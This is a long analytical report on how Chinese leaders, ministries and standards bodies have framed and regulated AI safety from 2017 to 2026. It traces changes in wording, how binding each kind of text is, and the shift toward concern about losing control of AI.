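# How China's official positions on AI safety have changed, and how provinces and companies act on them

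## Who speaks for the Chinese state on AI safety, and how binding is each kind of statement?

China's government published its first national AI strategy, the New Generation AI Development Plan, in July 2017. The plan was mainly about building an industry, as Sheehan (2023) notes in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, but it also set a timetable for writing rules up to 2030. Since then, Communist Party leaders, ministries, technical committees and official newspapers have issued speeches, laws, standards and commentaries on AI's risks. These first focused on unwelcome online content and ethical lapses, and now also cover misuse by attackers and systems that people can no longer direct or stop.

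Official Chinese statements on AI safety differ greatly in how binding they are. A regulator can use a ministry's rule to order a chatbot offline. A sentence in a speech by Xi Jinping, who heads both the Party and the state, imposes no duty on any company, but ministries may spend the next year working to carry it out. A reader who doesn't know who made a statement, and in what kind of document, can easily mistake one committee's advice for national policy, or a national priority for a slogan.

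### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The Party's Central Committee used it in two neighbouring clauses of a July 2024 decision. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) examines that decision. The first clause is about strengthening the *wangluo anquan* (网络安全), or "cybersecurity", system. The second is about oversight of *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全), which the Party's translators rendered as "the safety of artificial intelligence".

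Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI risk, pointed out in its newsletter AI Safety in China that official translations of some earlier documents used "security" for the same Chinese word. Only the English changed, so the new translation is weak evidence that officials in Beijing had changed their minds, and somewhat better evidence of how the Party wanted foreigners to read the sentence.

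Context often shows whether *anquan* means safety or security. In a 2018 speech, Xi called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan judges that leaders who used this phrase were thinking more about national security and sovereign control than about how the systems behave. Companies that run recommendation algorithms must complete an "algorithm *anquan* self-assessment report", where the regulator's main concern was the spread of politically sensitive content. Alex Colville of the China Media Project found a similar emphasis in the 2025 standards for generative AI. The standards list 31 "main safety and security risks", with violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official public morality, at the top, although some of the other risks would be familiar to engineers anywhere.

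For Colville, this is reason to doubt that Chinese officials and Western laboratories mean the same thing by "AI safety". The 2024 decision suggests otherwise. It places the AI clause after food and drug safety and biosecurity, in a passage that also covers disaster relief, and deals with generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concludes that the Committee meant large threats to public safety, not content. Both readings can be right because different bodies wrote the two texts. When the context leaves the meaning unclear, Sheehan writes "safety/security", as does ChinAI in the title of *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, its translation of a 2025 paper from a state think tank.

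### The speakers

The Party outranks the government in China, and Xi leads the Party as General Secretary. The Politburo is a group of some two dozen senior leaders who also hold study sessions on chosen themes. The Central Committee is a much larger body that adopts the major decisions at its full meetings ("plenums"). Sheehan found little sign that Xi personally settled the AI rules written up to 2023, although many outside observers assume he does this for every important policy. State media did not credit Xi with directing the rules, and many provisions originated with scholars and think tanks. Xi still set the direction, and nobody below him would contradict his stated wishes.

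The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations and runs national campaigns such as AI Plus, its 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy and public services. The National People's Congress passes laws, but progress on a general AI law has been slow. The State Council announced preparations for a draft in June 2023. In November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (the planning ministry), was still promising to speed up AI legislation, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a Vietnamese news report.

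Ministries and agencies have therefore written most of the binding rules, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator of online content. In Sheehan's reconstruction, the CAC usually brings an issue before the Central Committee and, once the Committee approves it for regulation, drafts the rule, often with experts from think tanks under other ministries. Finally, it has other ministries co-sign the rule, which commits them to it and helps with enforcement. Four bodies signed the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms: the CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the market regulator.

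The CAC also works through TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. The CAC guided the committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework may preview later standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence while it was in no hurry to issue new binding rules.

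Other ministries speak about AI safety within their own areas of responsibility. MIIT oversees manufacturing and telecoms. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) handles research and research ethics, and it played a secondary role in the early binding rules. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, has become more vocal. Its minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on national security, including AI, in the Party journal Qiushi in April 2025, as AI Safety in China reported. In September 2026 he called for a system to prevent and control AI risks to be built quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on advanced models, which its spokesperson justified by the need for "safety and controllability", as The Straits Times reported in *China plans AI export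 curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The Foreign Ministry presents China's position abroad, but it is not the only body that does. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science, represented China at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Provincial governments rank below the national bodies and mostly pass on their policy. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) used a trained classifier to compare pairs of earlier and later Chinese directives on AI. The classifier labelled 9.7% of the national pairs as a change of direction, compared with 1.6% of the provincial pairs.

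Sheehan cautions that the ministries compete with each other, and that each wants the levels above it to adopt its policies. A minister who warns about AI may be sincere and may also be seeking a larger role.

### Legal force and political weight

Chinese law ranks official texts by authority. *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects 337,056 central documents from 1949 to 2023 and sorts them by level. Laws and decisions of the National People's Congress have the highest authority, followed by administrative regulations, typically from the State Council, and then the rules of individual ministries. Standards and guidance rank below these. *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) orders AI policy similarly, from binding regulations down to voluntary measures.

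Officials and executives also consider a statement's political weight, meaning how senior the speaker is and how awkward it would be to have ignored the statement. No statute sets this ranking, and analysts would disagree about parts of it, but it clearly differs from a ranking by legal force.

| Kind of text (greatest political weight first) | Usual issuer | Legal force | Political weight |
|---|---|---|---|
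| Leader's speech or initiative | Xi Jinping | None by itself | Highest; sets the direction for everyone below |
| Central Committee decision | Party plenum | None on companies; Party members must carry it out | Very high |
| Five-year plan | Central Committee proposes, legislature approves | Guides government work; few enforceable duties | Very high; lower governments write matching plans |
| State Council opinion | State Council | Instructs ministries and local governments | High |
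| National law | National People's Congress | Highest | High, but varies by clause |
| Departmental rule | CAC and ministries | Binds companies, with penalties | Moderate |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | Ministries and the standards administration | Binds makers and sellers | Moderate to low |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Committees such as TC260 | Voluntary on paper | Low, though regulators may test against it |
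| Guidance | Ministries, expert committees, TC260 | None | Low, though it may preview a rule |
| Newspaper commentary | Party newspapers | None | Depends on the paper and the author |

Legal rank is also a poor guide to how binding a provision is. In October 2025 the legislature added Article 20, on AI, to the Cybersecurity Law. Under Article 20, the state is to support research, data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines and monitor risk more closely. The article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, and Concordia AI concluded in AI Safety in China that it is mainly a policy signal and creates no new binding obligations. A recommended standard ranks far lower but can constrain companies more. A company must file a public chatbot with the CAC before it can legally launch it in China, and Colville describes meeting the CAC's standards as part of that step, so a company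 that wants to launch has little choice but to follow a "voluntary" standard.

Two ministries have addressed humanoid robots with instruments of different strength. In late 2026 MOST released ethical guidelines for robot research, whose five principles include "safety, controllability and human oversight". *Not Quite the Three Laws of Robotics, but at Least a Start*, by karlof1, reprints the Global Times report on them. On 2 December MIIT said it would seek comment on developing a mandatory standard. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that the proposal would require robots to identify themselves as robots whenever they are on and let users switch off the emotional mode with one touch. A laboratory can ignore the guidelines without breaking the law, but a manufacturer may not sell a product that fails a mandatory standard.

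An announcement of draft rules can also impose binding requirements. The Commerce Ministry issued the export controls of October 2026 as a draft, open for comment for a month. But according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the same announcement required companies to start registering any export of the listed technologies immediately, which no earlier revision of the list had done.

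Commentary has no legal force, and its weight depends on where it is published. In September 2026, a professor named Zou Zugeng wrote in Guangming Daily, a Central Committee newspaper, about governing AI through cybersecurity law. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, notes that Guangming Daily is aimed at academics and other intellectuals, unlike the general political People's Daily, and that Qiushi reprinted the article. Such an article shows which arguments the Party is content to circulate, but it does not commit a ministry to anything.

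### How a fixed phrase works

Officials convey much of this political weight through fixed official phrases, called *tifa* (提法). A leader or central document introduces a *tifa*, and lower-level officials repeat it word for word because a paraphrase might look like disagreement. Once everyone uses the same words, small changes and omissions stand out.

An official phrase can have fixed wording and still be vague. In *Decoding Xi Jinping* (2021), the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang places Xi's "China Dream" in a long line of lofty, vague slogans and asks how bureaucrats will interpret a newer one, "common prosperity". Xi's phrase "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" likewise set a goal for AI policymakers but left them to work out the details.

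A phrase can also gain authority when a more senior figure adopts it. In September 2021 an expert committee under MOST published a set of ethical norms, including one to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms were soft law from a single ministry's advisers, and Sheehan cautions that they did not necessarily represent the leadership's view. In October 2023 Xi put almost the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative. This gave the phrase no more legal force, but any ministry could now cite it as Xi's position to support its own projects. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson cited it to defend the export controls.

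Readers of official statements also look for phrases that are being used for the first time. After a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Concordia AI noted that the official summary contained the first government use of "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI. It took this as a hint of greater concern and perhaps of faster work on standards. Anyone can check earlier documents to confirm that a phrase is new, but the reason for the change is guesswork. The leadership may have changed its assessment, or a drafter may have chosen a stronger adjective. Older phrases also stay in use. Policy advisers still invoke the saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, so officials can quote the leadership just as easily to support speed or caution.

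### Clear permission, clear prohibition and deliberate ambiguity

Ang argues that Beijing deliberately mixes clear and ambiguous commands to local officials, a practice she calls "adaptive policy communication". Scholars had long held that Beijing issues vague directives and lets local governments fill in the details. Ang thinks this account is incomplete, since a country of China's size could hardly run on vague directives alone. As Sun and colleagues summarise her scheme, a "black" directive clearly states what officials can do, a "red" one clearly states what they cannot do, and a "grey" one is ambiguous about both.

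Her example is rural industry. In 1979 the State Council neither approved nor banned enterprises run by village collectives, but told local governments to explore according to local conditions. Some experimented cautiously, and the experiments did well. In 1984 the central government clearly endorsed these enterprises, after which their number jumped. Her example of a prohibition is the 2011 national cap on water use, which Beijing divided into quotas and wrote into officials' evaluations.

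When a statement permits something, officials can safely spend money on it and copy what others have done. When it prohibits something, they are expected to inspect and punish, with little room for bargaining. When it is ambiguous, they can try something small or wait for clearer instructions, and their choice depends a good deal on what helps their careers.

Ang tested the idea on 4,923 directives that the State Council and the Party's central office issued between 1978 and 2017. She found that 34% were clear commands (20% black and 14% red), 23% were vague (grey), and the rest were routine notices. "New industries", a category that includes AI, had the highest share of grey directives, at 59%. Her data end before the state began its crackdown on large technology companies in late 2020, so that figure describes a more permissive period.

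Sun and colleagues, with Ang among them, later split the scheme into five categories. They separated an open invitation to experiment ("Yes, do it flexibly") from ambiguity ("You may or may not"), and a demand ("Yes, you must") from a permission ("Yes, you can"). Three coders with knowledge of Chinese policy needed three months of training to apply the categories consistently, so a casual reader will often get them wrong. But the distinctions are real, since the coders' agreement rose from 0.67 to 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

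Their corpus ends in March 2023, before the three AI sentences that follow, so the coders labelled none of them. Two are easy to classify using the published definitions. The promise in Article 20 to support AI research and the supply of data and computing power is a permission. A city official can cite it when proposing a subsidised computing centre, and nobody will punish a city that doesn't build one. The 2026 rule on AI companions, which AI Safety in China covers in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, prohibits companies from offering virtual partner services to minors, and the official's task is to find companies that break it.

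The Central Committee's 2024 call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" is harder to classify. A coder might count it as a demand because the verb is an order, but the sentence names no ministry, sets no deadline, and doesn't define *anquan*, the word translated here as "safety". A provincial official could set up a testing centre, add a paragraph to next year's plan, or do nothing until a ministry follows up, and defend any of these as compliance.

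It is unclear whether the vagueness was deliberate. In *Governing by Ambiguity*, a study of policy on China's platform companies, Qing and Chan (2026) treat ambiguity as a way for the state to exercise power, a less benign view than Ang's. Alternatively, the drafters may have named no ministry because they didn't know which was in charge. Sheehan reported in 2024 that several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI governance. Ang also says that Xi's anti-corruption campaign has made many officials prefer inaction to initiative, so ambiguous wording may produce no local experiments. The wording alone can't show which explanation is right, but later events can partly do so. If ambiguity was a way of learning, the centre should at some point endorse a local scheme that worked, as it did with the rural enterprises in 1984.

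## What did officials mean by AI safety between 2017 and 2023?

In the New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, the State Council aimed for China's core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, with related industries reaching 10 trillion by 2030. In the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a translation project now based at Stanford University, the plan's opening account of AI's risks is one paragraph of four sentences, after longer paragraphs on international competition, economic growth and public services.

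In that paragraph the State Council warned that AI might change the structure of employment, unsettle legal and social theories, violate privacy and create challenges in international relations. It did not list online content among these risks. Officials were to minimise the risks and ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI".

The plan's more practical instructions come near the end, among its supporting measures. The State Council asked for a system to monitor and assess AI's security, for designers to answer for what they build, and for tougher discipline against companies that abuse data or invade privacy. It named employment as the near-term worry and social ethics as the long-term one, and it wanted China to be able to assess and control AI's security risks by 2025. It also listed "robot alienation" among the problems that countries should study together. The term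 appears without a definition, so it is thin evidence of what the drafters feared, though a reader today might take it to mean machines that stop serving their makers' purposes.

The State Council also expected AI to make the state more secure. It hoped AI would detect changes in group psychology early and play an "irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability". So from the beginning *anquan* covered both protecting society from AI and using AI to protect the political order.

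Xi Jinping addressed AI safety on 31 October 2018, at a Politburo study session on AI. The state news agency's account, translated by DigiChina (2018), has several long paragraphs on research, industry and public services, and one sentence on risk. In that sentence, Xi called for stronger "analysis and prevention of potential risks", for protecting the people's interests and national security, and for AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable".

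The rest of the speech helps to explain "controllable". Xi wanted critical AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", which fits Sheehan's reading of the phrase as largely about sovereign control. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, used similar words in a white paper of September 2018. It called for the "secure and controllable development" of sensors, chips and basic algorithms, to end what it called a "stranglehold" on China's industry (excerpts translated by DigiChina, 2019). A chip can be controllable in this sense even if nobody understands the model it runs.

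The State Council had used the phrase fifteen months earlier, but other bodies now cited Xi for it. The standards committee's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*, from October 2019 and translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), opens with his remarks. It then lists national security, ethics, cybersecurity, personal safety and privacy as the risks that had drawn public attention.

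### Principles without penalties

The science ministry, MOST, gave "controllable" a more technical meaning, based on how a system works rather than who owns it or what it publishes. In June 2019, an expert committee under the ministry published eight governance principles. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, calls them the most official formulation of China's AI ethics at that point. Under the heading "secure/safe and controllable", in DigiChina's translation (2019), the committee asked for systems that people can explain, audit, supervise and trace, and that resist tampering.

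In its last principle, the committee asked developers and officials to keep studying "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", but it didn't name the risks. Researchers and companies had already begun discussing AI principles. New America's *Translation* records that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released its own on 28 May, and an industry alliance released a draft pledge of self-discipline on 31 May.

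In September 2021 the same committee published a longer set of ethical norms, with six basic requirements and eighteen specific ones. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS told the South China Morning Post, in *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines*, that this was the government's first real specification on AI ethics, and that earlier texts had offered only high-level principles. The norms include the sentence "Ensure that AI is always under human control", which Xi later adopted almost word for word.

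Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, calls that sentence the first hint that concern about frontier AI had entered policy discussions. The surrounding text makes the hint weaker. The sentence before it, in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), gives people the right to refuse an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction and to shut a system down at any time. The committee might have included the right to shut a system down because it worried about runaway machines, or because it worried about customers who can't get past an automated service. It also told people to "not underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks", and CSET notes that it didn't specify any means of enforcement or punishment.

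AI ethics gained more political weight in March 2022, when the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued opinions on the ethics of science and technology, drafted by MOST. Sheehan says the opinions concern the internal ethics arrangements of scientists and developers, and single out AI, the life sciences and medicine as areas of particular concern. The leadership left most of the work to institutions that would be checking themselves.

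### The harm behind each binding rule

The CAC wrote binding rules for companies, starting with news feeds. In 2017 the Party turned against ByteDance's news apps, which used algorithms to choose what each user saw. Sheehan traces the official term "algorithmic recommendation" to this episode. Party officials believed that such feeds weakened their ability to set the public agenda. In December 2020 the Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, the first time a Party policy document had specifically done so.

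A year later the CAC and three other bodies issued the rule on recommendation algorithms. Platforms had to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and manually adjust their lists of trending topics to match government priorities. They also had to use a new registry to declare any algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and to give details of the training data.

Officials added other concerns to the rule as it moved through the bureaucracy. Journalists and academics had documented how delivery apps pushed couriers into dangerous schedules, and the final text protects workers whose hours are set by an algorithm. It also bars excessive price discrimination and designs that lead users into addiction or overspending, and it lets users turn off recommendations. The text does not use the term "artificial intelligence".

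Deepfakes prompted the rule on "deep synthesis", the official name for AI-made or AI-altered text, sound, images and video. Tencent had promoted the term as a less alarming substitute for "deepfakes", and regulators adopted it. The rule prohibits fake news and requires a conspicuous label wherever synthetic content might mislead the public. Users must register under their real names, and platforms must prompt them to get consent before they edit another person's face or voice. The rule had a political aim, since it also requires content to "adhere to the correct political direction", but it was also meant to prevent misuse against individuals.

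The CAC completed this rule on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its wording already covered most generative AI, but CAC officials considered it inadequate because labels designed for faked videos do little about a chatbot's written answers, and because the rule applied only to services delivered over the internet. On 11 April 2023 they published a new draft for comment.

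### How the generative AI rules changed

The draft would have made providers responsible for the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, and would have required output to be "true and accurate". Sheehan doubted that any company could comply. Developers train large language models on text from millions of websites, which nobody can check for truth, and no developer had found a way to stop the models from inventing facts. The draft also banned training data that infringes intellectual property, which would be similarly difficult to check.

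Scholars, companies and policy advisers debated the draft for three months through public workshops, academic articles and corporate lobbying. Critics objected that the accuracy clauses were technically impossible to meet, and that strict rules might crush a young industry while China was trying to catch up and its growth prospects were under discussion. The regulators had reason to listen because they depended on outsiders for technical knowledge. At the CAC's first meetings with companies about the algorithm registry, company representatives reportedly had to use metaphors and simplified language.

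Seven agencies issued the final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in July 2023. Sheehan called it "significantly less restrictive" than the draft. The main clauses compare as follows.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of products that serve the public in China | Services offered to the public in China; other research and internal use exempt |
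| Political content | Output must reflect core socialist values | Same duty |
| Training data | Providers must ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Intellectual property | Training data must not infringe it | Same duty in substance |
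| Prohibited output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities; no three-month limit |
| Users' identity | Providers must collect real identities | No separate clause |
| Security assessment and registration | All public services | Services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law set a penalty | No fines of its own; relies mainly on existing laws |

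The accuracy clauses changed most. The draft required companies to guarantee accurate output, but the final Interim Measures only require them to make an effort. If a chatbot invented a court case, its provider would have breached the draft, but under the Interim Measures it can argue that it took reasonable steps. The CAC relaxed requirements that engineers could show were impossible to meet. It kept the duty on political content, which mattered most to the Party, although engineers can't fully guarantee compliance with that either.

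Some of the other concessions were smaller than they looked. The deep synthesis rule already required companies to verify users' real names, so dropping that requirement from this rule freed few companies from it. The narrower test for registration uses the same wording as the 2021 rule, and regulators can apply it to almost any popular chatbot.

The new limit on scope was a concession that matters more for the wider dangers of AI than for censorship. It let a laboratory develop a very capable model without following these rules, as long as it didn't offer the model to the public. That makes sense if the harm comes from what a chatbot tells millions of users, but less sense if the harm could begin inside the laboratory, for example with a model that its developers can't control.

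It is harder to say whose pressure produced each change. The softened clauses match objections that scholars and companies had raised, which suggests the drafters heard them but doesn't show who persuaded whom. The planning ministry and MOST, which both have a strong interest in growth and research, signed the Interim Measures. MOST had signed neither of the two earlier rules. The two ministries may have demanded changes as a condition of signing. The CAC may equally have softened the text first and then invited them to co-sign, as it usually does.

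### What was new in the April 2023 readout

On 28 April 2023, while this argument was still going on and seventeen days after the CAC published its draft, the Politburo held a meeting on the economy. The official readout contained one sentence on AI, in which the Politburo told officials to value the development of general artificial intelligence, build an environment for innovation and pay attention to preventing risks.

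Xi had given a similar warning about risk in 2018, but the word "general" was new. Xi's 2018 readout referred throughout to a "new generation" of AI, and the leaders' advisers treated general AI as remote. In a lecture that year, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the standing committee of the National People's Congress that machines had outdone people at particular tasks such as Go, while general AI was "still in its starting phase" (Tan, 2018, in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). Less than five years later, the Politburo was treating general AI as something for officials to promote.

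The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can mean either a system that matches people at every kind of task or a general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT. The second meaning seems more likely, because the readout used the term in a discussion of the economy a few months after ChatGPT's release. The Politburo also did not name the risks. They could have included false information, lost jobs, dependence on American technology or loss of control, and a ministry could choose whichever fell within its own responsibilities.

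The Politburo's sentence put development first and risk last, so companies and scholars who wanted a looser rule could now argue that the CAC's draft was out of step with the Politburo. It is unknown whether this argument decided the matter, but the Interim Measures did add explicit support for innovation alongside the duties they imposed. The sentence is a weaker sign of the leaders' attention than the 2018 study session. The Politburo didn't hold another study session on AI until April 2025, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

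### Did safety mean only censorship?

The binding rules offer some support for equating Chinese AI safety in these years with censorship. Sheehan ranks control of information as their overriding goal, because it serves political and social stability. Most of what could get a company into trouble with the CAC concerned censorship, though a delivery platform could also get into trouble for endangering its couriers.

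Chinese officials and their advisers were writing about the risk of losing control of AI well before ChatGPT. In 2018 China's standards administration published a white paper on AI standards, written jointly by more than 30 academic and industry organisations. The white paper warned that a system acting without further human instructions could have "unforeseen consequences for humanity" (excerpts translated by DigiChina, 2018). It said AI was harder to contain than nuclear technology because skilled people can build it without expensive infrastructure and nobody can easily track its spread. It proposed making a system's design goals consistent with the interests and morals of most humans, a problem Western researchers call alignment.

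CAICT's white paper of the same year sorted AI's dangers into six classes: cybersecurity, data, algorithms, information, society and national security. The information class is mainly about content, which comes up again under national security, where CAICT mentioned public opinion. The other dangers include hidden backdoors, biased data, decisions that nobody can explain, mass unemployment, physical injury and military uses. CAICT also urged countries to avoid an AI arms race. It listed censorship and the monitoring of public opinion among AI's useful security applications, so the paper used *anquan* to cover both the risks of unexplainable algorithms and better tools for deleting posts.

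Some of the wider discussion concerned war rather than managing online speech. A February 2019 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) describes a private conversation with a scholar at a military think tank, who supported mechanisms "similar to arms control" for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics. He doubted that they would work, because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor. This was one person's opinion.

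None of this amounted to a fear of human extinction. Tan told the legislators in 2018 that AI might bring "loss of control over security", and he described a foreign report on malicious uses of AI. But he called the idea that robots would rule the world within 30 years a misconception that could hold back AI's development. The 2018 standards paper similarly asked policymakers to set aside "superficial press speculation", apparently out of concern that talk of robot rulers would keep them from taking accidents, liability and misuse seriously.

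Gao Wen, the Peking University computer scientist who had lectured the Politburo at its 2018 session, went further in a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence that could repeatedly improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities. He and his co-authors wrote that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan considers the paper notable because Gao sat on several of the government's high-level science advisory bodies. It shows that someone with access to the leadership held this view, but not whether he ever raised it with them. Sheehan judges that extreme risk stayed on the margins of Chinese technical and policy debate until ChatGPT appeared.

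Concern about extreme AI risks moved closer to official circles during 2023. In June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day forum on frontier safety, where leading Chinese computer scientists spoke with Western ones. In October Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Another co-author was Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms, so by then at least one senior adviser on official AI ethics had signed a warning about extinction.

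Researchers were also publishing more. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted an average of six Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier models over seven months from April 2023, and nearly fifteen a month over the following six. Because the count includes only work on large models and scientific AI, part of the rise must reflect how quickly researchers everywhere were turning to large models. Concordia AI also found that the safety projects of China's influential industry associations still dealt mainly with content and data security.

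By the end of 2023, the leadership's language had also changed. Xi had endorsed human control in his Global AI Governance Initiative, and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit. But the CAC's three rules still didn't require companies to test whether people could keep control of their models.

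## How has the leadership's position on AI risk changed since 2024?

Xi's call in October 2023 to keep AI under human control was part of a diplomatic initiative addressed to other governments. In July 2024, the Central Committee gave the Party's own officials an instruction about AI safety in the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about every five years. The Party's English version uses the phrase "oversight systems". Sheehan offers "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" as a more direct translation, which sounds more like work for a regulator.

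Since 2018 leaders had asked for AI that was safe, reliable and controllable, a goal that left the means open. In its 2024 decision, the Central Committee asked officials to create new oversight, but it was vague about the dangers and named no new ones. An accompanying official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", almost the same worries that the State Council had listed in 2017. People's Daily soon published a commentary that went further.

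### From oversight to emergency response

In early 2025, one of China's seven most senior officials warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained competition in AI, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 then listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The Third Plenum had already placed AI near disaster relief, but the plan went further by treating an AI failure as an event the state should be ready to respond to.

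*Anquan* can equally mean "safety", and "safety incidents" could include accidents. The listing alone doesn't show what the drafters expected, since it would cover both a cyberattack carried out by AI and a faulty model that many hospitals depend on.

The Politburo's study session on AI followed on 25 April 2025. In CSET's translation, Xi told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, application standards and ethical rules, and to build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". In the Chinese readout printed by Guiyang Evening News (2025), the three systems are 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应. Xi has since repeated the Chinese wording exactly in two speeches.

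The three systems follow the steps a state takes against floods or infectious disease. Officials watch for trouble, warn people when it approaches and act when it arrives. This approach assumes that some failures will get past the rules, whereas the CAC's content rules mainly require companies to block banned output in advance. The new wording therefore suits accidents and large-scale misuse better than censorship, although a monitoring centre could also watch for political rumours.

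State media summarized Xi's speech in six paragraphs, one on risk and the others on research, industry, public funding, education and foreign cooperation. Xi used "controllable" in both its older senses, to describe chips and basic software that don't depend on foreign suppliers (自主可控) and to describe AI itself (可控). The summary includes a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" but does not mention loss of control.

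In May 2025 the government published a white paper on national security that included AI among the issues it covered. AI Safety in China reported that a scholar of international relations at Tongji University argued around the same time for going further and treating AI's existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, as a national security issue. Classifying AI as a national security issue can bring powerful ministries into AI policy, but it doesn't establish which risk they should deal with first.

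### A clause in the law and a line in the five-year plan

In October 2025 the Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. They call for stronger AI governance through better laws, regulations, policies, standards and ethical norms, according to China Daily. The list closely follows the one Xi gave in April, and putting it in a five-year plan makes it last longer. The recommendations also aim to promote growth. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the newspaper that they make AI "a key driver for industrial upgrading".

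The legislature added its AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law in the same month. Wang Xiang, the spokesperson for its legislative affairs commission, announced the clause before the amendment's second reading, as MLex's *China's top legislature plans AI safety framework in overhaul of Cybersecurity Law* (2025) reported. The clause, now Article 20, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

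Of Xi's three systems, Article 20 covers monitoring but not early warning or emergency response. It also gives regulators a statutory basis for later AI rules, as The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* points out. For example, officials drafting a rule on model testing can now cite the law as well as a speech.

### Xi names loss of control

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", and state media published a summary the next day. In the translation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank (*At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, 2026), Xi asked officials to "guard against related risks" but didn't name any. The Party journal Qiushi published the whole speech on 1 June, a day after CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's foreign arm, announced that it would.

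In the full text, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Planning Ahead for and Developing Future Industries"), Xi (2026) repeated the three systems from April 2025 and said officials should use them to prepare for new kinds of risk, such as technology getting out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethics and abuse of data.

For four months, anyone relying on the summary would have thought Xi had said nothing about control. The April 2025 readout is the same kind of summary, so it is weak evidence of what he did not say at that session.

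The January speech covered more than AI. Xi listed quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain–computer interfaces, "embodied intelligence" (AI in robots and other machines) and 6G, so the phrase "technology getting out of control" could refer to an engineered microbe as easily as to a robot.

On 17 July 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech devoted to AI. Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second in the leadership, had opened the conference the year before. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he asked countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end he called for measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控). In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

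| | April 2025 study session | January 2026 study session | July 2026 conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI | Future industries, including AI in robots | AI |
| What the public saw | Summary | Summary, then the full text in June | Full text the same day |
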